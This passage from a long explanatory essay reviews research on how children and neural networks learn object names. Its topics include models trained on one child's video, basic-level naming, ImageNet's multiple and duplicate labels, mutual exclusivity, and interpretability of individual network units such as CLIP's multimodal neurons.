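When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on only the roughly 172,000 pairs that Gemini had rated as matching, it scored 88.8%, higher than when they used all 1.69 million. Its score fell sharply when they removed these pairs from the full collection, but rose slightly when they instead removed the same number of other pairs with similar nouns and lengths. Most of the speech therefore either didn't help the model learn names or slightly hurt its learning.

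Speech about things out of view had some value for learning how words relate. Frank and colleagues compared how similar the model's noun vectors were with how closely related people judge the nouns to be. The correlation reached 0.31, and nouns from the same everyday category, such as animals or clothes, clustered together in nine of ten cases. Training only on pairs in which the speech matched the picture gave a lower correlation than training on all pairs. When a parent talks about cows and horses while neither is in view, the sentence doesn't help the child recognise a cow, but it does carry information about which words belong together. A model trained on the transcripts alone did better on this measure, at 0.45. The visual model's similarities still matched human judgements to some extent after correcting for what the text alone could explain.

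### Do categories have to come first?

Frank and colleagues conclude that cross-situational learning can work on real childhood experience, but only with a strong representation of the visual world. To call a new object a "cup", a learner has to treat it as similar to the cups that were present when people said the word. If the vision network already groups cups together, a few good examples are enough to attach the name. If it mixes them with plates and saucepans, each example helps the learner name little besides that particular cup. On this account, good visual categories come before names.

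The experiment supports part of this, showing that names are much easier to learn with good visual groupings than with poor ones. It can't rule out that names help form the groupings, because the researchers froze the vision networks before introducing any words. Frank and colleagues themselves leave open whether children develop visual representations before words or along with them, and whether some of these representations are innate products of evolution.

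The good vision in this experiment also came from training on 1.7 billion images, which would take a child 118 years to see at one image per second and 4,000 waking hours a year. People had selected those images, and their choices can introduce some of our categories, as with ImageNet. So children must get good vision in some other way, and training on video from their point of view with current methods has not reproduced it.

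The learning curves differ as well. Frank and colleagues converted the amount of training data into developmental time, on the assumption of 4,000 hours of experience a year. By this measure, their whole collection amounts to about seven months of waking life. For the children, they used reports from parents about which words their child knew, and assumed that a child picks the right picture for a known word and guesses otherwise. If a fraction p of children know a word, their expected score is

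p + (1 − p)/4,

or 40% when one child in five knows it. One-year-olds have had more hours of experience than any of the models, yet they know few of the test words. In the second year their scores climb far more steeply than the models' scores do. The models improve gradually from small amounts of data onwards. On a harder picture test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model reached only 48%, partly because some of the words never came up in the recordings.

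The comparison is rough, since each point on a model's curve comes from a separate model trained on a random part of the data, and the children's data come from parents' reports rather than a picture test. But the curves differ greatly in shape. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's word learning might speed up because their memory, attention, vision and social understanding improve. If so, a child's vision and vocabulary develop at the same time, and a fixed vision network is a poor model of either.

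### Units for things nobody named

If visual categories can form without names, a network trained on a child's video should have categories for objects that nobody named in the recordings. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for such categories in CVCL. They labelled individual units of its vision network with CLIP-Dissect, which gives each unit the word that CLIP matches best to the pictures that activate it. The possible labels were 30,427 words, many of which never occur in the child's recordings.

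CVCL has no vector for "rug", for example, because the word is not in the transcripts it learned from. Ke and colleagues took the unit with the best-fitting "rug" label, showed the network four Konkle photographs, and counted the answer as right if the unit was most active for the rug. They did the same with three other vision networks.

| Units from | Training | Classes named to the child | Classes not named to the child |
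|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | one child's video and speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| DINO network | the same child's video, no words | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt | ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | images and captions from the internet | 91.6% | 88.7% |

CVCL's units did almost as well on unnamed classes as on named ones. The network trained without words did just as well. Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that the model developed visual concepts beyond the language in its training, much as infants recognise objects before they learn what to call them.

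The agreement between the first two rows of the table is less surprising given how CVCL was trained. Its vision network was trained on the video with DINO, then frozen, apart from the added layer, before the speech was introduced. The words therefore couldn't change its inner units, whether for named or unnamed objects. This means the comparison doesn't test whether words would have affected the units, and if CVCL has a unit for rugs, that unit came from the video alone.

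It is harder to say whether the network has such units. The researchers used CLIP, a model trained with captions, to choose which unit to call "rug", and they based that choice partly on the Konkle photographs that they then used for the test. Choosing units with the test photographs can inflate the score. If 4,000 units responded to pictures at random, each would have a (1/4)⁵ chance of winning all five of the trials that Ke and colleagues ran per class, so on average about four units would do so for any given class. Someone who picked the best unit after looking at the results would then find a perfect "rug unit" in a network that had learned nothing. Ke and colleagues did not select units by their test results, and their procedure was more demanding because it matched a label to a unit's response across thousands of pictures. But they used the Konkle photographs in both steps, so the score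 is probably somewhat too high.

Ke and colleagues included a network with random weights as a check. CLIP-Dissect found units for about 28% of the 200 Konkle classes in it, compared with just under half in CVCL, so more than half of CVCL's coverage is available without any training. A random network still responds to colours, edges and outlines, and some of these happen to pick out a class in photographs with a white background. They show the random network's accuracy on the four-way test only as a line in a graph, without giving the number, so the 28% is not directly comparable with the 76.8%.

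The scores also cover only classes for which the program found a unit. In an appendix, Ke and colleagues list 31 named classes and 49 unnamed ones, but some of the unnamed ones are doubtful. "Ceilingfan" and "golfball" count as unnamed, although "fan" and "ball" are on the named list, and the child may well have heard a name for these things. The child may never have seen some of the other objects, such as a telescope, a rosary and a lawnmower, and Ke and colleagues had no access to the video to check. A "telescope unit" might respond to long dark tubes of any kind, which would be enough to pick a telescope out of four unrelated objects.

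Silva and colleagues applied a similar test to all 135 Konkle classes whose names do not occur in the recordings, and CVCL's units scored 53.1%. If the 49 classes from Ke and colleagues' list had again scored 76.8%, the other 86 would have averaged about 40%. This calculation is rough because the two procedures differ in their details, but it suggests that the 76.8% score depends a good deal on which classes are included. Even so, 53.1% is about twice the rate of guessing. These results suggest that a child's video contains enough regularity for a network to form some useful groupings without words. There is much weaker evidence that the network already has a unit for each word the child has yet to learn.

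The groupings are also poorer than those of networks trained on more varied pictures. Ke and colleagues found that CVCL's early layers, which respond to features such as colour and texture, resemble those of the ImageNet network and CLIP. Its last layers differ sharply from theirs and contain fewer units for distinct objects and scenes. A child's home has plenty of colours and edges, but perhaps not enough variety of objects for this method of training.

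### What infants sort before they speak

Infants can't report their categories, so psychologists measure where they look. Infants tend to look longer at something new. In 1993 Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed infants of three and four months a series of cat photographs, followed by a new cat next to a dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they had grouped the cats together in a category that excluded the dog. After a series of dogs, however, they did not look longer at a cat. A common explanation is that the dogs in the photographs varied so much that a cat fell within their range. If so, the infants based their groups on the pictures they had just seen, and those groups did not match the English words "cat" and "dog".

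Infants also treat objects as units well before they talk. Silva and colleagues cite classic experiments in which infants a few months old follow an object that moves or passes behind another. This ability is close to what the whole-object constraint requires, since a child who already divides the scene into objects has fewer candidate meanings for a new word.

Silva and colleagues tested whether a similar head start would help a network. They used a separate program to outline the objects in each frame and followed each object through a few neighbouring frames. During training, an utterance could match any one of these objects as well as the whole frame. On 15 categories from the SAYCam child's video, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. Without the part of the training that matched speech to objects, it fell back to 70.3%. The change helped most with things that are often small or half hidden,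 raising accuracy from 29% to 42% for baskets and from 26% to 39% for feet. But accuracy for balls fell from 86% to 75%. This is modest support for the idea that dividing the scene into objects makes words easier to learn, because the average gain was 2.6 points and each model was trained only once.

Infants hear speech from birth, so none of these findings rules out an influence of language on their categories. Most children say their first words around their first birthday, but tests have found signs that they understand common nouns at six to nine months. Ke and colleagues cite a head-camera study in which the first nouns infants learned tended to name the objects they saw most often. This fits the view that infants become familiar with an object before they learn its name. But people also talk more about things that are always around, which could produce the same pattern.

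Names can also change what a child attends to. In an experiment published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching toddlers of about 17 months invented names for objects grouped by shape. The toddlers began to apply new names to objects of the same shape, and outside the laboratory they learned object names faster than untrained toddlers did. If learning some names teaches a child that shape matters, then words help build the categories that later words name. Categories may come before names for a child's first few nouns but not for the next hundred. None of the experiments with frozen vision networks could detect this effect.

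### How far the comparison with children goes

The models do support one kind of claim about children. A simple network that learns nouns from a child's surroundings is a counterexample to the argument that those surroundings are too cluttered, and speech too loosely connected to them, for anyone to learn nouns without special knowledge of language. The network has to receive what the child received, but it doesn't have to work like a child. The model in *Science* meets this condition fairly well, since it learned both vision and words from one child's recordings, though its scores were modest. Frank and colleagues' best model doesn't meet it, because it learned vision from internet data.

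Claims about how children learn require training that more closely resembles a child's experience, and the way the data is presented is a serious problem. A child lives through each day once and in order, but engineers shuffle the recordings and train on them many times. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this difference alone prevents any conclusion about human learning from such models. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*. CVCL scored 57.3% when they trained it on shuffled data for 400 passes, but only 27.5%, barely above chance, after a single pass in chronological order.

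Jiang and colleagues then built a model that goes through the video once, in order, but stores earlier material and repeatedly trains on samples from it. The model also divides the video into events of about three minutes and learns to tell them apart. It scored 43.4%. This weakens Bowers's objection, because word learning does not depend entirely on shuffled data. But the store can hold frames equal to 60% of the video. In a comparison of store sizes, cutting it to a fifth of that lowered the score from 45.0% to 38.5%. It is unclear whether a child's memory can do anything comparable.

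The models also can't affect what happens in the video. A child picks up the cup, turns it round, drops it and looks to see where it went, and each of these actions changes what the child sees next. The network receives the frames that resulted from the child's choices, but it can't bring an unfamiliar object closer or look at it from behind. Vong and Lake say that more realistic models should include, among other things, learning from action and social interaction.

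Social cues may be the most important thing CVCL lacks for learning names. Toddlers pay close attention to what a speaker is looking at or pointing to, and Frank and colleagues cite studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues learned words faster. These cues could help a child find the small share of speech that is about something in view. CVCL cannot pick out this speech, so it trains on every utterance alike. In the run that reached 88.8%, Gemini had selected the useful utterances beforehand, which it could do only because it had already learned from people what the words mean.

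## Whether each thing gets one name

The word tests in the experiments with children's video accepted only one answer per picture, so the only right word for a cup was "cup". In everyday English, the same animal can correctly be called a dalmatian, a dog, an animal and Rex. Naming is one-to-one only if each thing has one name and each name belongs to one thing. English breaks the second condition too, since "crane" means both a bird and a lifting machine. For words like "dog", which apply to millions of animals, a one-to-one relation only makes sense between words and kinds of thing.

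### The name people usually choose

Speakers who know several names for a thing mostly use one of them. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) studied names that form levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They argued that one level, often the middle one, is the most useful, and called it the basic level. Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common. Kitchen chairs have many, but living-room chairs share most of them. Of the three categories, "chair" is the broadest whose members still have a lot in common.

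Rosch and colleagues put this in terms of cue validity, the probability P(category | cue) that a thing with a certain attribute belongs to the category. A category's total is the sum of these probabilities over the attributes its members share. If the sum included other attributes, the broadest category would always have the highest total, because anything that barks is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a dog.

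The researchers asked 90 students to write names under pictures of 54 objects. Some students got packets in which a broad name such as "furniture" would have been enough to tell the pictures apart, while others needed a specific name such as "kitchen chair". This made almost no difference to the names they wrote. Students gave a basic-level name 532, 533 and 530 times out of about 540 in the three kinds of packet. They gave a more specific name only 14 times in all, and a broader one once. Other students from the same population knew all the broad names and most of the specific ones, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. For living things, the basic level was "bird", "fish" and "tree", one step broader than the researchers had first expected.

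Rosch and colleagues had chosen objects that fit neatly into levels, and they counted levels rather than words. Names vary more for objects in photographs of ordinary scenes. In *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020) gathered names for 25,000 objects in photographs, a collection called ManyNames. According to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), about 36 people saw each object marked with a red box and typed the first name that came to mind. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) reports that over 90% of the objects received more than one name, with an average of 5.7. Some of these names differ in level, like "chihuahua" and "dog", while others group things in different ways, like "cake" and "dessert".

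The average of 5.7 can make people seem to disagree more than they do. If 31 of 36 people write "dog" and the other five each write something different, the animal has six names, although 86% of people agree. Some people also named the wrong object, because the box did not always make clear which one it marked. Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues reported this problem in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* and released a checked version of the data. Real variation remained, much more for some kinds of object than for others.

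### How a classifier ends up with one name

A classifier that uses softmax has to divide a total probability of 1 among its labels. Take one with only two labels, "dalmatian" and "dog", and suppose it gives a photograph a score of 3 for each. Softmax turns these scores into

e³ / (e³ + e³) = 0.5

for each label. Raising both scores to 10 changes nothing. The alternative is to pass each score z separately through the sigmoid function,

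σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which gives about 0.95 for "dalmatian" and 0.95 for "dog". Separate outputs can also reject both names. For a photograph of a teapot with a score of −3 for each label, the sigmoid gives 0.05 twice, while softmax still gives 0.5 twice.

Changing the formula doesn't help much if each training image still has only one label. Suppose people label half the pictures of a certain kind of portable computer "laptop" and the other half "notebook", with no visible difference between them. In sigmoid training, each output p has its own loss, and for these pictures the average loss for "laptop" is

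−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.5, and the same holds for "notebook". The network therefore outputs 0.5 for both names, just as it would with softmax. To reach 0.95 for both, it needs training images that have both labels.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues tried sigmoid outputs with ImageNet's single labels. After 270 passes through the training data, a ResNet-50 scored 77.8% with sigmoid outputs and 76.9% with softmax. They counted only the network's highest-scoring answer, so this small gain doesn't show whether the network gave high probabilities to several correct names.

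A softmax network can still learn something about the other names. Beyer and colleagues checked the second and third choices of ordinary classifiers against a list of all valid labels for each image. These choices were right less often than the first but far more often than chance.

### Several labels for one image

Many ImageNet pictures fit more than one label. When ImageNet's makers paid people to check the pictures, they asked only whether a given object was present, without suggesting other classes, so the label is often the search term used to find the picture. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes an image labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. Engineers often train networks on random crops of pictures, so a network may receive a piece of the barn with the label "ox".

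Several groups have re-examined the 50,000 images that researchers use to test classifiers. Beyer and colleagues had six networks propose labels and asked five people to judge each proposal, skipping images on which every network agreed with the original label. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. About 29% of the re-annotated images contained several objects or fell into classes with synonymous names. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a similar exercise in which people selected all the relevant labels from a short list for 10,000 of the images.

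Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to mark every object that stands out at first sight in each image of the full set. They found that 33.3% of the images need more than one label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from the 1,000 classes. They report multiple-label rates between 11.0% and 21.6% for four earlier efforts. They attribute the difference to their more exhaustive search, so the rate depends partly on how thoroughly annotators search.

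Most of these images have several labels because they show several things, so they aren't evidence against each thing having one name. Of the 16,666 images with multiple labels, 15,754 contain at least two separately marked objects with different labels. In the other 912, about 5%, all the labels belong to a single object. For instance, a cardigan is also labeled "wool", and an agaric is also labeled "mushroom". The count of 912 understates how many objects have two names, because such objects also appear in the other images and the annotators picked one label when two classes meant the same thing.

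Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, list such duplicates, including "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglasses" and "sunglass". They ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training pictures for "laptop" and "notebook". When its output was one of those two names, it matched the original label 45% of the time for laptops and 79% for notebooks. The average is 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

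Some ImageNet labels also cover several kinds of thing. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and tigers. OpenCLIP classified 57% of the training pictures in this class as tabby cats, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

Networks trained on ImageNet can learn which of several correct labels the dataset's makers tended to use. More than 75% of the test images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which all have their own ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official label for about 30% of the images in the "desktop computer" class. Two of the best classifiers matched it for 71%.

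Volkov and colleagues' corrected ImageNet labels support the same conclusion. They raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model that takes images and text, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. GPT-5.4 probably lost points under the old labels because it gave correct names that ImageNet's makers hadn't chosen.

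### New words for unnamed things

Mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name, can help a child work out what a new word means. In a test that Markman and Gwyn Wachtel published in 1988, a child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and an unfamiliar object and is asked to "show me a dax". Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object. The assumption can also help children learn the names of parts. A child who already calls an animal a "dog" may guess that "paw" means something other than the whole dog.

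There is a lot of evidence for this tendency. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, by Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, combines the results of many studies of it, and *Mutual exclusivity*, an online summary of their data, covers 146 experiments with 2,505 participants. But the tendency is only a preference, and children have to override it to learn that a dalmatian is also a dog. It is weaker in bilingual children, who regularly hear two words for the same thing, according to *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024).

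Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested whether standard networks share this preference. They paired 100 invented words with 100 objects at random, one to one, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs to output the object for each word. They then entered each of the ten remaining words and added up the probability the network gave to the ten remaining objects. A learner that had worked out the one-to-one rule would score 1, while an untrained network scores about 0.1 because ten of the 100 objects are unused.

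In tests of over 400 networks, almost all scores fell from 0.1 towards zero as training went on. The networks learned from one-to-one data but still matched new words to objects that already had names. Training on thousands of pairs did not help.

The loss explains why. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of object k is

p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 if k is the right answer and 0 otherwise. An object that is never the right answer always has y_k = 0, so the slope is always positive and training keeps pushing the object's score down. By the end, the network gives these objects almost no probability, even when the word is new. Training with softmax therefore discourages the network from giving a new word to a new thing.

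*Deep daxes* (2020) reports two ways to produce mutual exclusivity in networks. One is to change the loss during training. The other leaves training alone and has the program reason about the speaker's choice of words when it picks an object. Suppose the program has ten words, one of which is "dax". For the cup, it expects the word "cup" with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01. For the unfamiliar object, it has no reason to prefer any word, so each has a probability of 0.1. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either object, the probability that "dax" means the unfamiliar one is

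0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

Here the network picks a word for each object, whereas Gandhi and Lake's networks picked an object for each word and never picked a new object.

CLIP-style contrastive training includes both kinds of competition, one in each half of its loss. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* describes a model trained in a similar way on spoken words and images. When the researchers played it a new word and showed it a familiar and an unfamiliar object, it consistently favoured the unfamiliar one. The preference was strongest early in training, and also when the model's image network had been trained beforehand. This is probably because training had pushed familiar pictures away from every word except their own, but had never done this to unfamiliar ones.

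Large models trained on much more varied data show less of this. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested several vision-language models, which take in images and text, on scenes with familiar and unfamiliar objects. The models had only a weak preference for matching new words with unnamed objects. When a scene had several unfamiliar objects, they made some use of other clues, such as a sentence placing the "dax" behind another object. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) found no mutual exclusivity in small models trained only on transcripts of speech to children. These models tended to predict words that had already occurred, and they had no objects to match a new word with.

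### Models that can give any name

A vision-language model that answers in text can call a picture "dalmatian", "dog" or both. Its output format allows any of these, so any preference must come from training. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found that Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) and Molmo 7B-D prefer basic-level names, such as "dog", as people do. The models also reproduced human experts' known tendency to use more specific names in their own field. Sawyer and colleagues think the models learned these habits from text and captions that people wrote. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

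According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models may also name the same colour differently depending on the object it appears on. They agreed well with people on typical colours but much less on others.

A model that has several names for a thing should also keep them consistent. If it labels the animal in a picture a dalmatian, it should classify the same animal as a dog and a mammal. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) tested this on six hierarchies of categories and found low consistency in both open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) notes that such models often get a middle level wrong even when the most specific name is right. For instance, a model could choose "dalmatian" from a list of breeds and then put the same animal in the cat family.

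If a model is right 90% of the time at each of four levels and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 66% of pictures (0.9⁴). If its errors came only from misreading the picture, they would tend to fall on the same pictures, and the figure would be closer to 90%. A model that gets the specific name right but a broader level wrong has recognised the animal, so its error suggests that it does not reliably connect the names with one another.

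Further training can reduce the problem. In *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a loss that rewards agreement between levels led to less inconsistency than ordinary cross-entropy. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, extra training on questions about hierarchies also improved consistency, but more on text questions than on questions about images. The paper therefore tentatively attributes much of the problem to what the language part of the model learned about categories before it was connected to images.

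None of these networks has learned a one-to-one relation between words and things. A classifier gives each image one name because it uses softmax and single labels, and even then each name covers many images. Vision-language models have no such limit, and the ones tested have learned to prefer one usual name while having others available, much as people do. They are much less reliable than people at tracking how those names relate to each other.

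## Whether single units stand for words

Engineers design each unit in a classifier's last layer to stand for one label. They don't assign meanings to the hidden units in earlier layers, but training might still produce one unit for dogs, another for wheels and another for snow. The hidden units would then resemble a vocabulary, with one unit for each word.

### Comparing units with outlined objects

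In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for units that stand for words by comparing where a unit is active in a picture with where people see a given thing. They studied convolutional units, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture and so produce a map of activations instead of a single number. To get the human labels, they merged several collections of pictures in which people had marked what was where. The merged dataset, Broden, covers about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, each with an English word.

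Network dissection starts by running all the pictures through the network and finding the activation T that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions:

P(a > T) = 0.005.

In every picture, the program marks the region M where the unit's activation is above T. It compares M with the region L that has a certain word in Broden and computes the intersection over union,

IoU = area of (M ∩ L) / area of (M ∪ L),

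adding up both areas over all the pictures. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit gets the word with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has two pictures, each divided into 100 squares. In the first, a dog covers 30 squares, and the unit is active on 12 squares, 10 of them on the dog. The second picture has no dog, but the unit is active on 8 squares of a shaggy rug. The intersection is 10 squares. The union is the 30 squares of dog plus the 10 active squares that are not on the dog, so the IoU is 10/40, or 0.25. This is far above the cut-off, even though half of the active squares are not on a dog.

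Bau and colleagues asked people to check the words that network dissection had chosen for units in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places. Raters agreed with existing human descriptions of 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of network dissection's words, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions.

Freiesleben finds the scores unimpressive. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and he sees no justification for a cut-off as low as 0.04. The ResNet units that Bau and colleagues display on their project page, for words such as "house", "dog" and "train", score between 0.087 and 0.293. Freiesleben adds that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most matches, pass the cut-off. Only about a quarter of the words in Broden match any unit, while some match many: up to 37 units in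 ResNet match "airplane".

A low score is hard to interpret because IoU depends on the relative sizes of the two regions. If they are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means they overlap on less than 8% of each region's area, and the word is a poor description of the unit. But network dissection counts only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, so M is small by design. If L is ten times as large as M, a unit that is active only on the right object can't score above 0.1, and a score of 0.04 means 42% of its active region is on the object. The cut-off therefore accepts some bad matches, as Freiesleben suspects, but a low score alone doesn't show that a match is bad.

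One unit with a low score was still quite a good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of its units matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. On ImageNet pictures, which the network had not been trained on, a simple threshold on that unit's activation alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

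The network's training labels did not include "airplane", but they did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and a unit that responds to airplanes helps to recognise such scenes. So a unit can match an English word that the network never received as a label. The labels may still have helped the unit form, since people chose them and some are for scenes that often contain airplanes. In the 2017 study, networks trained without labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, had many units for textures but few for objects. Those training methods are older than SimCLR and DINO, so the result is weak evidence about image-only training today.

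### Choosing a word from a list

Outlining objects by hand is slow, and network dissection can't find a match for anything missing from Broden. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, let CLIP do the matching instead. Their program needs only a set of pictures without labels and a list of words, usually the 20,000 commonest in English. CLIP computes how well every word fits every picture. The program then records how strongly the unit responds to each picture, takes the 100 pictures with the strongest responses, and gives each word t a score of roughly

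log p(t | these pictures) − log p(t).

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word a high probability for the pictures. The second lowers the score of words that would also suit most other units' pictures. The unit gets the word with the highest score.

Some word always has the highest score, so every unit receives a name whether or not it fits. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in an early layer that the program named "music", although neither human annotators nor another program could find a clear description for it. Another unit probably detects stripes, but the program called it "zebra". A third responds to white backgrounds, but the program missed this.

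The method works well on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is known. Given the 1,000 class names to choose from, it picked the exact one 95% of the time. It did less well on hidden units. Two evaluators judged whether the chosen word described the ten pictures that most activated each of 500 units, and the average score was 65.5%, counting "maybe" as half a point. In a larger survey, people rated the words 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they also gave random words from the list 2.61, so a mildly favourable rating is weak evidence that a word fits.

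Oikarinen and Weng estimate from the first of these tests that 20% to 30% of the units in two networks have no simple description. That share depends on how strict the cut-off is, because even the units above it had an average score of only 0.75.

Judging a unit by the pictures that activate it most strongly can also be misleading. Oikarinen and Weng found that the words they assigned to units usually suited the top 0.1% of pictures, but that pictures from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only loosely related. A unit named "dog" may respond moderately to many things that aren't dogs, and the next layer receives those activations too.

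### Units that respond to a thing and its name

The most striking evidence that single units stand for words comes from CLIP. In 2021 OpenAI described a unit in one version of CLIP that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, both in drawings and in photographs of people in costume. OpenAI compared it to a human neuron, reported by Quiroga and colleagues in 2005, that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Other units in CLIP respond to famous people, facial expressions, regions of the world or styles of art. OpenAI considered most of the units it examined easy to interpret.

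A spider and the written word "spider" share no shape or colour. English connects them, and CLIP learned from English captions. Visual similarity could explain the airplane unit, but not a unit that responds to both an animal and its written name.

The same grouping leads to misclassification. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds to piggy banks and also to the characters "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this unit fire. Photographs of handwritten words often caused errors too, so the attack needs only pen and paper. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names. Writing in the picture activates some of the units that the object it names would activate, and this moves the picture's vector towards the vector of the wrong name.

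Wittgenstein compared naming a thing to attaching a label to it, and in these tests the label is almost literal. A person who sees a dog wearing a sign that reads "piggy bank" can read the sign and still see the dog, but CLIP often treats the writing as evidence of what the picture shows. This probably helps in training, because captions tend to mention the words on book covers and shop signs. But someone who knows a name can tell it apart from the thing it names, while a unit that responds the same way to both does not distinguish them. OpenAI ran these tests on the 2021 version of CLIP, so they don't show how often current vision-language models make the same error.

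CLIP's units also respond to associations that aren't part of a word's meaning. OpenAI found a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, and an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America. Some things that CLIP recognises seem to have no unit. The researchers noticed that it could often recognise when their own photographs came from San Francisco, but they couldn't find a San Francisco unit, or a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city", that explained this. They suspected that this information corresponds to a direction involving many units, or to something more complicated.

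### Several things in one unit

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things people regard as unrelated. Freiesleben discusses an example from Chris Olah and colleagues, who used activation maximisation, a method that repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise the activation of one unit. From slightly different starting images, the method produced images resembling cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees for the same unit. Freiesleben warns that these images depend heavily on the settings and that people tend to see what they expect in them. But researchers also find polysemantic units using ordinary photographs. In their 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues show one unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to "white ellipsoids and jets".

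*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes one recent explanation, called superposition. On this account, natural images contain more useful features than a layer has units, so the layer represents the features as directions that are not at right angles to one another.

Take a layer with two units, whose activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. (For simplicity, let them be negative as well as positive.) If the layer has to represent cats, cars and bees, it can space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

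cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), bee = (−0.5, −0.87).

The cosine between any two of these directions is −0.5. The next layer can measure how much "cat" there is in an activation vector by multiplying the vector by the cat direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A picture of a cat gives the vector (1, 0), which produces readings of 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for bee. The last two readings are interference, since the picture shows neither a car nor a bee. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the interference.

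With a cat and a car in the same picture, the vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still detects the right two things, but at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), as if the picture were empty. Superposition therefore works best when the features rarely occur together. A layer with hundreds of units also has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two features interfere much less than they do in this example.

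As in the earlier example of two units and four breeds of dog, neither unit stands for one thing. The first has an activation of −0.5 for both cars and bees, so only the second unit's activation distinguishes them.

Two experiments test whether single units are a good place to look for words. In the first, Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 units, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it, but the number of different words that matched fell by 80%. The original units therefore match our words much better than random directions do. A common explanation is that the network applies its activation function to each unit separately, which gives single units a special role in the calculation.

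In the second experiment, Klindt and colleagues compared single units with directions they found by sorting an early layer's activation vectors into clusters and taking one direction from each. They found the five pictures that activated each direction most strongly, and another network rated how similar those pictures were. On average, the pictures for these directions were more alike than the pictures for single units. This fits superposition but doesn't prove it, since the result would be the same if the layer had room for all its features but they didn't line up with the units. The network's ratings also agreed with people's only moderately well, and only for early layers, where features are mostly colours and textures.

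Many researchers have since stopped treating the single neuron as the natural thing to explain. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as anything that produces one number for each input, including single neurons, directions across many neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned features.

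### What happens when units are removed

A unit can match a word perfectly and still make no difference to the output, so researchers also switch units off and measure what the network can no longer do. They often compare the damage with the unit's selectivity for a class,

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the unit's average activation for that class and m₂ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reported that selectivity is a poor guide to how important a unit is for the network's task, and suggested that good networks may not need selective units.

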